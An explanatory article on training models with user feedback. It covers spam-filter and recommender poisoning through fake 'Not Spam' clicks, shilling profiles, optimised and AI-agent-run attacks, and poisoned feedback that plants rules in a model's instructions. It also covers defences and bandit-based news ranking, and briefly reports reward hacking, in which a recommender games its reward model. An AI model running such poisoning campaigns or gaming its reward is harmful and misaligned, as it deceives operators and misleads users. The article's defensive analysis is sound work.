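# Training models on crowdsourced user feedback: adaptation to unknown data and the risk of manipulation

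## Why a model may need to learn from its users, and what that exposes

An online shop's recommender is a program that chooses which products to show each visitor, based on records of purchases, clicks and star ratings. A shop that trains its recommender in March has no such records for the products it adds in April, so the program can rank them only by what they share with older stock, such as maker, category or price. The shop can address this by continuing to train the model after release on customers' reactions. Operators of spam filters, news feeds, coding assistants and chatbots have also trained their models this way. However, people who want to steer the model can send reactions too.

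A model's data distribution is the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its right output y. It is the product of p(x), how often x occurs, and p(y | x), how likely y is to be the right output for x. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in the training data and the distribution in use. A change in either factor can cause it. April's new products change p(x). The weather changes p(y | x), because a visitor who searches for "something for the bedroom" may want a blanket in January and a fan in July. Cold start is the period in which a new item or user has too little feedback for the model to judge it. A false rating also does the most harm during this period, because there are few honest ratings to outweigh it.

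User feedback here means any reaction to a model's output that the operator can record and use for training. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a star rating or a vote. Implicit feedback is what the operator infers from behaviour, such as a click or an accepted suggestion. Implicit feedback is attractive because many users never give a rating, but it needs interpretation because people also click out of curiosity or by mistake.

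### The feedback loop

A model trained on feedback repeatedly shows outputs and learns from people's reactions to them. Outsiders often influence which outputs it shows, since a seller writes the product listing and a chatbot's user writes the request. They also fully control their own reactions. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, describes attackers who deliberately draw biased answers out of a chatbot and then give those answers a thumbs-up. Someone who rates only one maker's products also skews the data, even if every rating is sincere.

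The operator then logs the reaction, usually with the account and the time. Outsiders cannot normally edit the log, but they can add to it and benefit from missing feedback. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, explains that Gmail users mark only the filter's mistakes, so engineers have to choose examples of correctly sorted mail from the messages nobody marked. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it can enter the training data as legitimate mail, which helps the spammer even if they send no feedback themselves.

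Before training, the operator turns the log into a training signal and decides how much each reaction counts. An outsider can make their reactions count for more by using accounts with an ordinary-looking history, or by spreading reports across so many accounts that none stands out. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that approved outputs become more likely. The outsider cannot alter this step, but its effects extend beyond the items in the log because the model generalises. A batch of "not spam" reports on one message can help similar messages get past the filter.

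Finally, the operator releases the new version, ideally after tests. Outsiders can watch its behavior to find out whether their effort worked; Taylor and colleagues mention that spammers regularly check whether their messages get through. The new version also determines what users see next and can react to. If false ratings have pushed a product up the list, it will collect honest clicks there, while products that have dropped out of sight will collect none.

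### What the alternatives miss

An operator could stop learning from user feedback and pay experts to label new data instead. Experts are harder to impersonate and can explain their judgements. But somebody has to notice a new kind of case before an expert can label it, and until then the model handles it badly. Taylor and colleagues report that the source and content of spam can change hourly during a dedicated campaign. Experts also can't give one label that is right for everyone when the answer depends on the person. Google defines spam as anything the user does not want, and some people want the bulk mail that others report.

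Simulated users are cheap, and outsiders can't bribe them. But a simulator reproduces only the behaviour that its builders wrote into it or that past data contained. Its reaction to an unforeseen product is therefore a guess, and a model trained on that reaction learns from the guess. The section on Cursor returns to this mismatch between simulated and real users.

A frozen model, which the operator never updates, is unaffected by false feedback as long as nothing else in the system learns. It suits a closed task but works poorly for a shop, because it knows nothing about stock added after training. Freezing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, does not always keep false feedback out either. Some newer systems leave the weights alone and store lessons from feedback as written instructions that the model reads on later tasks. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines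 poisoned feedback in such a system, where the lasting effect is a rule in those instructions.

The most direct recent argument for continued learning comes from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Its subject is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that training tries to raise. Most such systems follow what the authors call "train-then-fix": developers train a policy, the rule that selects actions, then freeze it and retrain only when performance has dropped too far. The paper names four reasons why the world departs from the training data after release:

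- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when repeated recommendations alter what users like.
- Conditions change for outside reasons, such as seasons, markets or worn hardware.
- The goals change, because regulators or owners revise what counts as good behaviour.
- Situations arise that no finite training phase contained.

If the environment is too complex for the system to represent, or if finding the best policy would take more data and computing power than anyone has, then any policy the system can reach will be imperfect in some situations. If the system still receives a reward after release, that reward shows where the policy falls short. A system that stops learning then misses improvements it could have made, so the best system never stops. The paper's term for this combination of limited capacity and available reward is "measurable deployment". A program that has provably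 solved checkers falls outside the definition because it has nothing left to learn.

Behdin and colleagues cite commercial systems as evidence, including one at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 Lyft introduced a method for matching drivers to riders that updates itself from the outcomes of its matches. Sending a driver across town changes which matches are possible next, so each decision changes the distribution of the method's own data. After extensive live trials that alternated between policies, Lyft's team credited the method with over $30 million in additional yearly revenue. The team also admitted that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust.

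The case for leaving updates to human developers rests on that difficulty. Developers can test a fixed model at length, record its failures and establish the limits within which it works, whereas a model that keeps changing can drift away from what they tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that conditions change, so a fixed model either degrades, perhaps unsafely, or has to wait for people to step in, which has its own risks. They accept periodic retraining as a form of learning, but object that it makes the timing and direction of each update depend on what the developers already know. They make a good case that deployed models need updates, but are less convincing on whether updates should take effect without anyone's approval. An operator can collect feedback continuously and still have a person examine each version before release. This delays updates, which may be acceptable for a shop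 but not for a spam filter in the middle of a spam campaign.

Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to cases where the operator can trust the reward. They count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. They discuss failures from worn sensors and from rewards that arrive late, rarely or never, but not from people who deliberately send misleading reactions. This may be a small omission for Lyft, since faking an outcome would presumably require staging a ride. It matters more for clicks and thumbs-ups, which take almost no effort to send.

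### Feedback poisoning: aims and access

Feedback poisoning means deliberately sending false or selective feedback so that training changes the model in the way the sender wants. The problem extends beyond ratings. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn from live traffic which requests to allow, observes that under such learning "the training population becomes part of the attack surface".

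A fake profile is an account created to send false feedback while passing for an ordinary user. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many accounts so that it counts as many users. A coordinated group consists of real users who agree to send the same kind of feedback towards a shared aim. The distinction matters because an operator can search for accounts with no separate person behind them and justifiably delete them, while the members of a coordinated group are customers, and some of their feedback may be sincere.

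The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For user feedback, the most important of these are the attacker's goals and capabilities, meaning which parts of the system they can influence.

Attackers may want to promote an item, demote an item, degrade the model as a whole, or plant a claim. In research on recommenders, the first three are called push attacks, nuke attacks and random vandalism (*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, 2024). The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that individual vendors typically promote or demote items, whereas degrading the whole system tends to serve a competitor, because bad recommendations drive users away from the platform. An attacker can demote a product without ever rating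 it, by promoting others until it falls off the list. An attacker who plants a claim in a language model wants the model to assert something false, or lean towards some view, whenever the subject comes up.

An attacker with one ordinary account can send only as much feedback as the operator accepts from one user. The damage depends on how that feedback is weighted, and it is greater when few other users have reacted to the same item. Using many accounts increases the damage, and choosing targets well increases it further. *IndirectAD* (2025) presents an attack that promotes a product by first linking it to a second, "trigger" item, through which it reaches the users the attacker wants. This attack needed fewer fake profiles than attacks that promoted the product directly.

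Normally, only insiders and intruders can insert or alter stored training data. When a model learns from its users, they can influence that data too. *AI Integrity* describes the data in such systems as "semi-public" because users generate it, and concludes that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour without breaking into anything.

Operators can monitor feedback for signs of manipulation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that learns from ratings which airlines its users prefer, and recommends tracking how fast feedback arrives and whether the mix of feedback is unusual. A sudden 400% increase in five-star ratings for a single tool, all from one region or one range of network addresses, would be a warning sign. But an airline that opens a popular route from one city may produce much the same pattern,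 and an assistant that discards those ratings will be slow to learn about the route.

### The Gmail attempts

Email has a long public record of feedback poisoning. Taylor and colleagues describe how Gmail's early filter tracked how much spam came from each internet address and domain, using both automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The filter used these statistics to calculate a reputation score, and it sent mail from senders with very low scores straight to the spam folder. Spammers therefore had a reason to make false "Not Spam" clicks, and they could easily get accounts to click from. They were already opening accounts by the thousand, with human helpers solving the picture puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups.

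Other providers had publicly dealt with the tactic before Gmail described it. In 2010 Microsoft sued an alleged spammer over messages to Hotmail users. An associate of the man had defended the mail by pointing out that many recipients had moved it from the junk folder to the inbox. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reported that the man was believed to have created those recipients' accounts himself, which would make the case a Sybil attack. A year later, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were casting false votes through accounts they had taken over from other people. Each false vote helped a spammer's address stay in use a little longer. The paper's detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a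 false positive rate of 0.17%.

The Gmail account comes from Elie Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview of attacks on Google's abuse filters. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate mail to shift the boundary the filter had learned. He reported at least four such large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not claim that any succeeded, so his account is firm evidence of the attempts but weak evidence of their effect. He also describes people using feedback against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app to lower its rating in the app stores. He describes them as a coordinated group that did not need fake profiles.

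Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, comparing each new filter with its predecessor on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly sorts a "golden dataset", a curated collection of known attacks and normal mail. These measures are sensible, but they make the filter somewhat less able to adapt. The limit per user also restricts a diligent user who reports a new campaign early. The comparison with the old filter flags any large change, even one needed because the mail itself has changed, and the golden dataset can include only cases that somebody has already seen.

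Google continued to rely on feedback, which Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, called "key to this filtering process". Companies now sell manipulation of that feedback as a service called "warm-up", in which a network of mailboxes opens a sender's messages, replies to them and moves them out of the spam folder so that the sender's mail appears to be wanted. GMass, a company whose software sends bulk mail through Gmail, ran a warm-up system across more than 80,000 accounts at a time. It closed the system on January 31, 2023, after Google threatened to cut off its access to Gmail's API, and conceded that warm-up works by fooling Google's systems. Growbots, another vendor, switched off its Gmail warm-up for the same reason. Mailwarm still advertises more than 50,000 active mailboxes, and Spamhaus, which tracks senders of spam, describes a growing number of businesses that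 use warm-up tools and fake engagement. Where the mailboxes belong to paying customers, the arrangement is closer to a coordinated group than to a Sybil attack.

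## Shopping recommendations: new products and fake ratings

Sellers have much the same reason to fake ratings as spammers have to fake "Not Spam" clicks. A product is easiest to promote this way when it is new, because many shops' recommenders use collaborative filtering. This method predicts what a customer will like from other customers' reactions, without using information about the product itself. The shop's records form a large table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. A filled cell holds a rating, or a 1 for a purchase. Nearly all cells are empty, and the recommender has to estimate their values.

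To estimate how Alice would rate a kettle, the nearest-neighbour form finds customers who have rated the kettle and whose other ratings resemble hers. It then averages their ratings of the kettle, usually giving the closest matches more weight. An item-based variant instead finds products that received ratings similar to the kettle's from the same customers, and bases its estimate on Alice's ratings of those products.

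Matrix factorisation gives each customer and each product a vector, which is a short list of numbers. One number might turn out to track low prices and another bright colours, though nobody assigns these meanings. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the product's corresponding number and adds the results, which mathematicians write as u · v. Training searches for the vectors that minimise

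Σ (r − u · v)² + λ (Σ |u|² + Σ |v|²)

The first sum covers the filled cells, where r is the actual rating. The second part penalizes large numbers, which stops the model from fitting a few ratings too closely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A new product's column is empty, so the nearest-neighbour method has nothing to average. In matrix factorisation, only the penalty term involves the product, and it is smallest when the product's vector is zero, so the model predicts the same rating for everyone. If the first customer to rate the product has vector u and rates it r points above average, the best vector for the product, with u held fixed, is r u / (λ + |u|²). This points in the same direction as the customer's vector, so the shop begins to recommend the product to people who resemble its first raters, whoever they are.

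A shop can shorten the cold start by also using product descriptions, but sellers write those and can make them misleading. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, compare this weakness to search-engine spam, in which people fill web pages with misleading keywords.

### Five fake ratings

Suppose a shop ranks products by their mean rating. A new lamp has five honest ratings that average 3.0, and its seller adds five fake ratings of 5. The mean rises to (15 + 25) / 10 = 4.0. If the lamp had 500 honest ratings with the same average, the five fakes would raise the mean only to about 3.02.

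The usual protection is a prior, which means that the shop scores every product as if it had already received a certain number of average ratings. With a prior worth 20 ratings of 3.0, the formula is

score = (20 × 3.0 + sum of the product's ratings) / (20 + number of its ratings)

| Ratings received | Plain mean | Score with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 honest, averaging 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 honest, averaging 3.0, and 5 fakes | 4.0 | 3.33 |
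| 500 honest, averaging 3.0, and 5 fakes | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 5 honest, averaging 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 80 honest, averaging 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With the prior, the seller would need 25 fake ratings rather than five to reach 4.0. However, the formula treats early honest praise in the same way as fraud. A lamp whose honest ratings average 4.5 scores 3.3 after five ratings, slightly below the mediocre lamp with its five fakes, and needs 80 ratings to reach 4.2. Neither the prior nor five fakes has much effect on products with hundreds of ratings. The prior therefore slows learning most for new products, which need it most because they have few ratings.

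The penalty in matrix factorisation involves the same trade-off. A larger penalty weight λ keeps a new product's vector closer to zero, so each early rating moves it less, whether the rating is honest or fake.

### What fake profiles contain

Collaborative filtering is harder to manipulate than a plain mean in one respect. An account that has rated only the lamp isn't notably similar to any other customer's, so its five-star rating has little effect on other customers' recommendations. Attackers therefore give their fake profiles a history of other ratings. Researchers call this a shilling or profile-injection attack.

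Burke and colleagues give a small example with ratings from 0 to 1. Alice has rated four books 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The honest customer most similar to her, with a correlation of 0.97, gave Eve's book a 0, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. Eve then adds five profiles that copy existing ones but give her own book a 1.0. One of them matches Alice exactly, and the prediction rises from 0.0 to 1.0. Using the three most similar profiles instead of one does not prevent this, because two of the three are Eve's.

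Eve has read everybody's ratings, which real attackers can rarely do. Studies have therefore concentrated on attacks that need less information:

- In a random attack, the other ratings in each fake profile scatter around the average of the whole data set.
- An average attack uses each product's own average, which many shops display. Burke and colleagues report that this is significantly more effective than a random attack.
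- A bandwagon attack gives top ratings to a few bestsellers, so that the fake profiles overlap with those of many customers.
- A segment attack gives top ratings to products that one group likes, such as gardening books, to reach the customers most likely to buy.

Experimenters typically make 1 to 5% of all profiles fake. On a site with a million customers, even 1% means 10,000 fake accounts. But a much smaller share can dominate the ratings of a new product. On the same site, 500 fake accounts would make up only 0.05% of customers, but if all of them rated a product with 50 honest ratings, they would supply ten of every eleven ratings.

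Item-based methods resist the simpler attacks better. An attacker can write a whole fake row, but can only add entries to a product's column, where the honest ratings remain. So Eve's copied profiles fail against an item-based recommender. Burke and colleagues then construct five other profiles in which Eve's book always gets the same rating as the books Alice likes. These profiles raise the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favourite from −0.78 to 0.77. An item-based method therefore makes the attack harder, but doesn't stop Eve if she knows what her target customers like.

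### Methods that limit the damage

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, examined how much the choice of algorithm matters. They mention a case in which somebody manipulated Amazon's recommender into suggesting a sex manual for gay men to people who viewed a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide. The motive may not have been commercial, but the case showed that outsiders could influence which products Amazon recommended together.

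They argue against nearest-neighbour methods with a constructed example in which attackers supply half the profiles. Each honest profile has a fake twin that copies its ratings and adds wrong ratings for the products it left unrated. The twins remain as similar to a customer as the honest profiles, however many products she rates. For every second product, the method predicts 2/3 when the right answer is 1, and this error does not shrink as she rates more.

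The alternative is what Yan and Van Roy call a linear method. It learns a probability for every possible pattern of ratings. Trained on honest and fake profiles together, it arrives at the weighted average of the probabilities it would have learned from each group separately, with weights set by the size of the groups. As a customer rates more products, her ratings fit the honest pattern better than the fake one, and the influence of the fake profiles on her predictions fades. For any such method,

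distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

where r is the fraction of profiles that are fake and n is the number of products the customer has rated. Distortion here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the fakes. If 10% of profiles are fake and the recommender would otherwise predict likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time, it can stay at 75% by asking each customer to rate at least 21 products first. By the same formula, half the profiles being fake would raise that number to 139.

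The bound holds even if the attackers coordinate and know both the algorithm and all the honest data. But it assumes that the customer's ratings follow the pattern the method would have learned from honest profiles alone. It also limits only the average distortion over the products she rates, while a fraudulent seller usually cares about one product. With 10% fakes, the bound would allow a distortion of nearly one star on a five-star scale if all of it fell on a single product. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they do not guarantee protection against significant influence on an individual product.

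A second class, the asymptotically linear methods, approaches the same behaviour as the data grow. The proof for these methods also assumes that honest and fake profiles come from two fixed distributions, so it does not cover an attacker who keeps changing tactics.

Yan and Van Roy tested the methods on 200,000 ratings of 500 films by 5,000 Netflix users, training on 4,000 of the users and predicting the ratings of the other 1,000. They then added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, which made up 10, 30 or 50% of the training set. Each fake profile gave top ratings to the same 250 films and realistic ratings to the rest. For users with long histories, the linear and asymptotically linear methods had much less distortion than the nearest-neighbour method, and both always stayed below the bound. For users with short histories, the asymptotically linear method lost much of its advantage.

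This is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters, but the attack was of only one known type, and it promoted half the catalogue, which no single seller would want to do. The robust methods were also less accurate than Netflix's own system at the time, and Yan and Van Roy present them as starting points for design. Customers with longer histories get more protection, so the methods help least on sites with many new customers.

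### From optimised attacks to AI agents

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) uses optimisation to attack matrix factorisation, in place of rules of thumb such as the average attack. It assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and all the honest ratings, but can add only a limited number of fake users, each with a limited number of ratings. The attack repeatedly adjusts the fake ratings in whichever direction most increases the attacker's gain after retraining. Li and colleagues admit that full knowledge seems an extreme assumption, but defend it as a way to measure the worst case.

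Li and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings. Both optimised versions did more damage than fake profiles with random ratings. The more damaging version picked films uniformly at random, which real people don't do, and a simple statistical test detected its fake profiles. The other version was also optimised to make its profiles resemble normal users. It did slightly less damage, but the same test could not distinguish its profiles from genuine ones. That test only examined which films the profiles rated, so a better detector might have caught them.

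More recent work has tried to design attacks that are more realistic and need fewer resources. *IndirectAD* tested its trigger-item attack on a matrix-factorisation recommender and two neural-network recommenders, with fake accounts making up 0.1% or 0.05% of users. It measured the share of targeted customers who would see the promoted product among their top 20 recommendations. On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts raised this share from zero to 1.14% for matrix factorisation and to 0.76% for each of the other two. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts reached 0.1% at best.

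So a handful of fake accounts can have a small effect, reaching about one targeted customer in 88 in the best of these cases. The evidence is weaker still on a smaller set of film ratings, where one fake account raised the promoted film's share by 0.38 percentage points, less than the 0.47-point difference between two runs without any fakes. The attacker in these tests had part of the shop's data and faced no checks on registration or behaviour. By default, the promoted products also ranked between the 75th and 95th percentiles for popularity, so the main results provide little evidence about new products.

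Attackers also have to fake the kind of feedback that shops use. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) focuses on purchases and views because real applications rely on such implicit feedback more than on star ratings. Where recommenders use written reviews, a fake profile that contains only numerical ratings stands out. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack that generates a plausible review for each fake rating. It argues that earlier attacks were far from practical and so may have made recommenders look more robust than they are.

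*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to run the fake profiles. One agent coordinates the others, which switch roles as the campaign develops. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues report that, with the same number of fake profiles, the group promoted its product more than strong earlier attacks did, disturbed other recommendations less and made representative detectors less effective. The results come from experiments rather than observed campaigns, but they cast doubt on detectors that judge each profile separately, because the agents can divide the work so that no single profile looks extreme.

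### What the defences cost newcomers

*Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 40 countermeasures that shops can use against more than 30 attacks. Most of these countermeasures also burden honest people, and the burden usually falls mostly on new customers and new products.

Classic detectors of fake profiles calculate statistics for each account and flag unusual values. Rating deviation from mean agreement, for example, measures how far an account's ratings lie from each product's average. It divides each deviation by the product's number of ratings, so disagreement counts most for products with few ratings, where fakes do the most damage. But an honest customer who is among the first to review a new lamp, and dislikes it when others are enthusiastic, also gets a high value, especially if they have few other ratings to offset it. Other detectors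 look for groups of unusually similar accounts, which can also flag honest fans who have all rated the same series of novels.

A stricter threshold removes more fakes but also more honest customers, and some fakes will pass any test of this kind. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) confirms the known limit that an attacker can copy real customers' profiles outright. Statistics that describe ordinary behaviour then fit the fakes too. Operators may also notice that recommendations have shifted but be unable to tell which accounts caused it. Burke and colleagues note that the shop may then have to correct for the bias without deleting any profiles. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the contest between attacks and defences as a cat-and-mouse game and propose recommenders with provable robustness instead.

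**Limiting influence until an account has proved accurate.** *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a way to cap the damage from fake accounts without having to identify them. Its Influence Limiter keeps a running balance for each rater. When a rating arrives, the system records how much it changes the prediction for a particular customer. If that customer later rates the product, the system raises the rater's balance if the change brought the prediction closer to her opinion, and lowers it if the change moved the prediction further away. The harm from a rater's next rating cannot exceed the rater's balance plus a starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the shop wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept.

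Suppose the shop accepts a total of one unit of damage from up to 1,000 fake accounts. Each new account starts with an allowance of a thousandth of a unit. An attacker can build up influence by rating honestly and use it up later to promote a fraudulent product, but all the fake accounts together cannot do more than one unit of net damage. A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

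An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny allowance, so the system ignores much of what their first ratings could have contributed. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). They also prove that any method with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed newcomer from someone guessing at random. Because the loss grows logarithmically, preparing for a million fakes instead of a thousand only doubles it when c is one unit. But if a Sybil attacker can create unlimited accounts, the system would have to discard everything honest raters contribute, so a shop still needs some way to limit how many accounts one person can create.

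For new products, the amount of useful information lost depends on who reviews them first. Established raters with a good record can change the prediction for a new lamp immediately. A new type of product may attract people who have never used the shop before, and their ratings will count for little even if they know the most about the product. The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on predictions. An attacker who anticipates how the recommender will combine a rating with later ones could cause harm that the balance does not record, and Resnick and Sami list this as an open problem.

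*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proves a related limit for communities whose members decide whom to deal with. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of dealings and does not depend on the size of the community. The guarantee holds simultaneously for several honest groups with incompatible tastes, which matters for recommendations because honest users can have unusual opinions.

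If a shop counts only verified purchases, each fake rating requires at least one transaction. Yan and Van Roy consider purchase data likely to come from honest users, but note that a shop relying on it alone gives up more plentiful signals, such as page views, that could improve its recommendations. They think requiring a credit card number from each user may work for some shops, but that on a service without payments it would intrude on privacy and drive people away.

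The rule also blocks ratings from some honest people, including those who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere. New products take longer to collect ratings too. If one buyer in ten leaves a rating, the lamp that needed 80 honest ratings to reach 4.2 needs 800 sales first, most of them while the shop still ranks it low.

A verified purchase also doesn't prove that the opinion is sincere. A seller who pays people to buy the product gets most of the price back as revenue, so a fake rating for a cheap item costs little more than the reviewer's fee and the shop's commission. *On the negative impact of social influence in recommender systems* notes that sellers still bribe customers although the practice is forbidden. Bribed customers are real people who make real purchases, and most of their other ratings may be honest, so they can pass checks on the transaction and the profile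 and, for a while, avoid a limit based on past accuracy.

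## News and video feeds: learning from clicks on new items

A recommender that needs 80 ratings to judge an item has time to collect them for a lamp that stays in a shop's catalogue for years, but a news story may lose its readers within a day. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) notes that collaborative filtering suits catalogues that hardly change and users whose histories overlap. A news site has fresh stories every hour and many first-time visitors, so it has to choose what to show while it is still learning which stories readers want.

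### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates, and learns about a machine only by playing it. On a news site, each story is an arm. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise, so a story's expected reward is its click rate. The site can exploit its existing data by showing the story with the highest click rate so far, or explore by showing a story it has less data on.

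Regret measures what the learning costs. After T rounds,

regret = expected clicks from always showing the best story − expected clicks from the stories actually shown

If the best story has a click rate of 5% and the site shows a story with a 3% rate 1,000 times, those rounds add 20 clicks to the regret. With good bandit algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, so each tenfold increase in T adds the same amount of regret.

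A simple method called ε-greedy shows a random story in a small fraction ε of rounds and the best story so far in the rest. It spends as many of its random rounds on stories that have already failed as on new ones. The upper-confidence rule, or UCB, directs exploration towards stories with little data. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, each story gets

score = click rate so far + α/√n

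where n is the number of times the site has shown the story and α sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. The site shows the story with the highest score.

Suppose α is 1 and an older story has drawn 500 clicks in 10,000 views. Its score is 5% + 1% = 6%. A story published an hour ago has drawn 4 clicks in 100 views. The site recalculates the scores after every 400 views.

| Views of the new story | Clicks | Click rate | Bonus | Score | Story shown next |
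|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | New |
| 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 7.5% | New |
| 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.3% | New |
| 1,300 | 39 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% | Older |

A site that only exploited would have dropped the new story after 100 views, because its 4% click rate was below the older story's 5%. UCB shows the new story another 1,200 times, and the site gets about 25 fewer clicks than if it had shown the older story. In return, a story whose true click rate is 8% can stay on the site after an unlucky first hour.

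### Yahoo's front page

Li and colleagues tested these methods on the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. Editors maintained a small pool of articles, refreshed every hour, from which the algorithm had to choose one to feature for each visitor. In May 2009 Yahoo set aside a random sample of visits, featured a randomly chosen article in each, and logged whether the visitor clicked. They tuned the algorithms on one day of this log, with 4.7 million events, and compared them on a week with about 36 million.

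Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on the log rather than live. For each visitor, they checked which article the algorithm would have chosen. If the visitor had actually seen that article, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the event. Because Yahoo had picked the articles at random, the remaining events are a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of live performance if visits are independent. With K articles in the pool, the method uses only one in K events, but it needs no simulator.

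Their own algorithm, LinUCB, estimates the click rate from features of the visitor, such as age, location and past reading. This makes it a contextual bandit, which can prefer different articles for different people. Its bonus is larger when few similar visitors have seen the article. One version learns about each article separately, while a "hybrid" version also applies what it learns about one article to others.

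The researchers split the traffic into a small part, where the algorithm explored, and a larger part, where it showed the article with the highest current estimate of click rate. The table gives the gain in click rate over plain ε-greedy in the larger part, first with all the training data and then with 1% of it.

| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| UCB without visitor features | 0% | 9.7% |
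| ε-greedy with visitor features | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| LinUCB, separate articles | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Most of the study's headline 12.5% gain came from personalisation, since ε-greedy with the same features gained 10.8%. The bonus for uncertainty mattered much more when data were scarce, as they are for a new story. It also reduced the clicks lost to exploration. In the small share of traffic used for exploring, plain UCB drew 18.3% more clicks than ε-greedy even with all the data. Each figure comes from a single run, though a large one. Editors had vetted every article, and the test included no one trying to mislead the algorithm.

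### Kuaishou: real reactions or a model of them

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains a much larger model on viewers' reactions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that generates the next video's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text. It serves feeds in the Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite apps, which reach 400 million people a day.

The previous version, OneRec-V1, learned from a reward model, a second model that scores the videos the recommender proposes. The team saw two problems with this. Generating and scoring proposals takes extra computing power, so V1 could do it for only about 1% of users. The recommender could also learn to exploit quirks of the reward model and earn high scores for videos that viewers do not prefer. This is called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. The team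 expects less of it when the reward comes from real viewer feedback, because there is no imperfect prediction to exploit.

Rewarding total playing time would favour long videos, so the team compares each viewing with the same person's past viewings of videos of similar length. A video played for at least as long as 90% of those scores 0.9. The top quarter of videos by this score in each training batch get a reward of +1, and videos with explicit negative feedback, such as a "dislike", get −1. The team leaves the rest out of training.

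Kuaishou compared the two sources of reward in A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. The table shows changes relative to OneRec-V1.

| App and measure | Reward model | Real feedback | Hybrid of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main app: time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Main app: watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Main app: video views | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
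| Main app: likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Main app: comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Lite: time in app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Lite: watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Lite: video views | +0.457% | +0.056% | +0.083% |
| Lite: likes | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |

The version trained on real feedback did better in both apps on time in the app, the team's most important measure, but did better on watch time and video views only in the main app. The version trained with the reward model got better results on likes, follows and comments in both. The team attributes this to the difference in rewards: its feedback reward depends mainly on playing time, while the reward model combines several goals. The results therefore show that the recommender improved on whatever the reward emphasised. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, which the test did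 not measure directly, and the two versions also learned from different samples. Playing time is only a proxy for satisfaction, because people sometimes watch to the end and regret it.

The team has clearer evidence for learning from the model's own recommendations. When the feedback covered only videos chosen by the older recommendation system, video views in the main app fell by 0.901% and comments by 4.982%. Adding users' reactions to OneRec's own recommendations turned these losses into gains of 0.716% and 6.392%, with about the same number of training samples.

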